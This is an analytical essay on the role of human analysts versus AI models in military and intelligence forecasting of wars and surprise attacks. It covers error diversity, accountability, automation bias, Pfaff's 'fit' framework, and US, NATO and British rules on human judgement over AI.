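An analyst may have information that a model trained on public text lacks, such as a secret report or a conversation with a nervous general. According to Klein, experienced analysts also notice when an event they expected doesn't happen. A database of events includes such absences only if somebody thought to record them.

The evidence that expert or secret knowledge improves forecasts is surprisingly weak. fp21 found that professionals with expertise in a region did no better on questions about that region, and people with access to classified information did no better than outsiders. But these findings are averages over many ordinary questions, and a secret source that is useless on most questions might be decisive on a rare one, such as whether a country will invade.

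One objection is that the government could give the model the information, and American policy is moving that way. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to start exchanging AI data and models across separate secure networks.

Models will still lack some information. Agencies show their most sensitive reports to very few people, and much of what an attaché learns at a dinner never gets into a file. But an analyst's knowledge is only useful if it reaches the forecast. At Minab, an analyst's note about the site was in a system cut off from the main database. The analyst who foresaw German reunification told superiors, but the organisation buried the warning. This argument therefore supports a procedure for adding human knowledge to a forecast, which requires more than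 employing knowledgeable people.

### Errors of a different kind

Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) argue in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that machines and people fail in different ways. In their example, a language model reads that a surgeon, who is a boy's father, can't operate on the boy. Asked who the surgeon is to the boy, the model answers that she is his mother. A similar riddle, to which "mother" is the right answer, is common on the internet, and the model follows that familiar pattern instead of the text. Better models may no longer make this mistake, but an attentive person would never make it.

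If people and machines really make different errors, each can correct the other. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition provided some support for this, since people and time-series models did well on different questions. But the surgeon mistake is easy to catch because the right answer is in the question. A forecast of 2 percent for a war that is about to begin is harder to catch because it looks like most other forecasts for countries at peace.

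Human analysts and models can't correct each other when both make the same mistake. Before the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli analysts had seen a false alarm in May, and a model would have learned from the same one. Human and machine errors may therefore be most alike in forecasts of surprise attacks.

Defenders of human involvement can reply that an organisation can make the analyst's errors differ from the model's by giving the analyst separate sources and asking for an independent forecast. But this weakens the case for people in particular, because a second model with different data could provide some of the same variety. Nobody has the data to determine which combination is best for new wars.

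### Who answers for the decision

The argument from accountability would hold even if machines forecast perfectly. A decision to use force can kill innocent people, and the survivors and the public are entitled to ask somebody why. A machine can produce reasons, but it cannot be punished by a court or voted out of office. Stadelmann and colleagues add that people should keep the capacity to show mercy. For example, a commander may decline to strike a target even when the rules permit it.

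A commander can answer for a strike or a mobilisation without having made any of the forecasts behind it, just as a captain is responsible for sailing into a storm even if a computer produced the weather forecast. Accountability for the decision is therefore a poor reason to have people compete with machines at estimating probabilities.

A harder objection is that a responsible person may have no real control. If an officer approves whatever the system recommends, holding that officer responsible gives the public someone to blame but doesn't change the decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay also fear that AI will spread judgement so widely within an organisation that "everyone is responsible, and no one is".

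Drawing on earlier work about "meaningful human control", Stadelmann and colleagues say that accountability requires more than a human presence or a formal veto. They say the whole arrangement of people and machines has to respond to human reasons and make it possible to identify who is responsible. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) combines meaningful human control with limits on system design and oversight throughout a system's life.

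On this view, accountability does support some checking of the model's forecasts. A minister can't fairly answer for a mobilisation without knowing how often the model has raised false alarms, whether the present case resembles those it was trained on, and whether anyone disagrees with its forecast. Someone has to be able to answer those questions, and the minister needs time to ask them but doesn't need to produce a rival forecast.

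### The case for leaving forecasts to machines

There is a case for leaving forecasts to machines. The best AI forecasters now roughly match skilled people on general questions. They can also update forecasts for every country every day, which would help with the low-probability dangers that busy leaders neglect. When the machine is the better forecaster, a person with the power to overrule it tends to make the results worse. On this view, a government that cares about accuracy should let the machine forecast and leave the decision to people.

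Experts may be the wrong people to overrule a machine. fp21 describes an experiment in which forecasters received high-quality advice from an algorithm. Those with national security experience were more likely to ignore the advice, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of people without it. An armed force that puts its most senior analyst in charge of the model may therefore lose much of the model's value.

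Human forecasts are also harder to score, because analysts often express them in words. US intelligence uses seven standard terms for likelihood. Mellers's team asked superforecasters what the terms meant to them, and on average their ranges were about twice as wide as the official ones. To test how much information such a coarse scale loses, the team then rounded numerical forecasts to seven categories. Rounding increased error by only 1 or 2 percent for forecasters in general, but by 6 to 40 percent for superforecasters. A machine that gives exact probabilities avoids this loss, and anyone can check its record.

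An overseer who never overturns a forecast catches none of the machine's errors, and may still make everyone else less careful. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College commentary, cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stay more alert when a machine fails more often.

The case for automation is strong for routine forecasts. Few ministries need a person to approve thousands of monthly estimates for small areas when most of the estimates will be close to zero. The case is much weaker for surprise attacks, because the evidence that machines match human forecasters comes from general questions, and only the best systems have matched them. Speed also matters less in strategic warning than in air defence. A government that has a week to consider a warning gains little from receiving the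 forecast in a second rather than a day.

People may still improve a forecast even when a model is as accurate as they are. fp21 cites two studies in which experts adjusted a statistical forecast. The average of the original and adjusted forecasts was more accurate than either alone, and equal weights worked best on average. This supports giving people's forecasts a fixed weight rather than giving people a veto. Both studies used statistical forecasts, so the right weight for people alongside a leading language model could be much smaller.

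### Pfaff's proposal

Pfaff, who directs strategic research at the War College, thinks armed forces are asking the wrong question when they ask whether a model is reliable enough to trust. That question works for software that identifies vehicles, because somebody can check the answer and retrain the model, but it works badly for plans and predictions of enemy intent, which nobody can verify in advance. A plan can fail and still have been the best one available, or succeed because of a spurious correlation.

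He borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer that more data can help to find, while a mystery has no objectively correct solution. For mysteries, he proposes to judge how well the whole system of people, models, data and procedures fits its environment. He divides fit into three parts:

- **Representation:** whether the system detects the relevant facts and presents them clearly, at a reasonable cost.
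- **Inference:** whether people and machines together produce plausible explanations that suit the situation, instead of relying on old or accidental correlations.
- **Adaptation:** whether the explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether feedback makes the system revise its view.

Commanders and their staffs would assess all three in every round of decisions and watch for signs that the system's picture of the situation was diverging from events. They would also look for the most plausible explanation of what they saw, and treat uncertainty as a signal to adapt. In October 1973, an analyst would have asked what else could explain the Egyptian build-up, and not only how often such build-ups had been exercises.

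The proposal has a clear advantage over evaluating the model alone. Stadelmann and colleagues calculate that if software is right about 95 percent of image patches, and an inspection needs 30 patches, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 percent. A campaign plan that depends on 30 separate forecasts would have the same problem, whether people or machines made them. Because at least one forecast will probably be wrong, how quickly the staff notice and recover matters at least as much as the accuracy of each forecast.

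Pfaff's dividing line between puzzles and mysteries works poorly for forecasting. Whether an army will cross a border by Friday is uncertain today, but the question will have a right answer on Saturday. One such forecast shows little about how reliable the forecaster is, but the Brier score can measure reliability over a few hundred. Armed forces would be unwise to stop measuring reliability where they can. The proposal is better suited to vaguer questions, such as what an enemy leader ultimately wants.

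Adaptation also needs feedback, which is available every day on a battlefield but hardly ever in strategic warning. Pfaff remarks that predators only have to catch enough prey to survive, but a country may not survive even one invasion it failed to foresee. He doesn't offer a numerical measure of fit, so two commanders could disagree about whether the same team was adapting.

Exercises could give forecasters feedback and measure how quickly they respond to a change. Halfway through a simulated crisis, the organisers could secretly change what the opponent wants while keeping the visible signs nearly the same. They could then count how many rounds pass before the team changes its forecast, and compare people alone, the model alone and the two together. They would also need control runs in which nothing changed, because otherwise a team that constantly suspected a change would score well. These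 exercises would test the novelty argument much more directly than average scores do, although the organisers could only include changes they had thought of.

### What official rules require

The best-known US rule, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), concerns weapons. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" leaves the amount of judgement open. The directive also requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

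The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it doesn't cover a model that estimates the chance of war. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as part of a weapon. That change would bring targeting software under the directive, but probably not a tool that warns a ministry about the risk of war next month.

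Trump's June memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The memorandum also replaced NSM-25, an earlier national security memorandum on AI. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the new memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than an outside regulator, accountable for AI.

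Unlike the directive, the memorandum covers forecasting tools, because it applies to all AI that the defence and intelligence agencies adopt. This AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which is close to a requirement to cope with novel inputs. It also ordered standard testing methods and a training curriculum within 120 days. But the memorandum doesn't require a person to make, check or approve a forecast. Its passage on the accountability of commanders and agency heads covers free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but not forecasting errors such as failing to predict an invasion.

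Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis, is the American rule that deals most directly with forecasts. It requires analysts to express and explain the uncertainty in their main judgements, as fp21 describes, and supplies the seven terms that Mellers's team tested. An analyst who includes a machine's forecast in an intelligence report would presumably have to do the same. Writing "the model gives 10 percent" would hardly explain the uncertainty if the model's training data contained no comparable case.

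O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Senate's text would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The text doesn't define what that judgement would involve. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote about it in June.

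America's allies use different wording. Australia's coalition partners have three policy formulations on AI targeting, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, call for clear human responsibility for AI applications. They aren't limited to weapons, so they should cover forecasting. In a 2021 statement that Probasco and colleagues reproduce, NATO also calls for better "strategic anticipation", but that goal doesn't specify who should do the anticipating.

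*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which sets out the British defence ministry's position, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Its broader principles call for clear human responsibility for AI systems and for users who understand them adequately. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies such principles across defence, so a British forecasting tool would need somebody responsible for it. As in the American and NATO rules, that responsibility doesn't include a duty to check each forecast before it reaches a commander.
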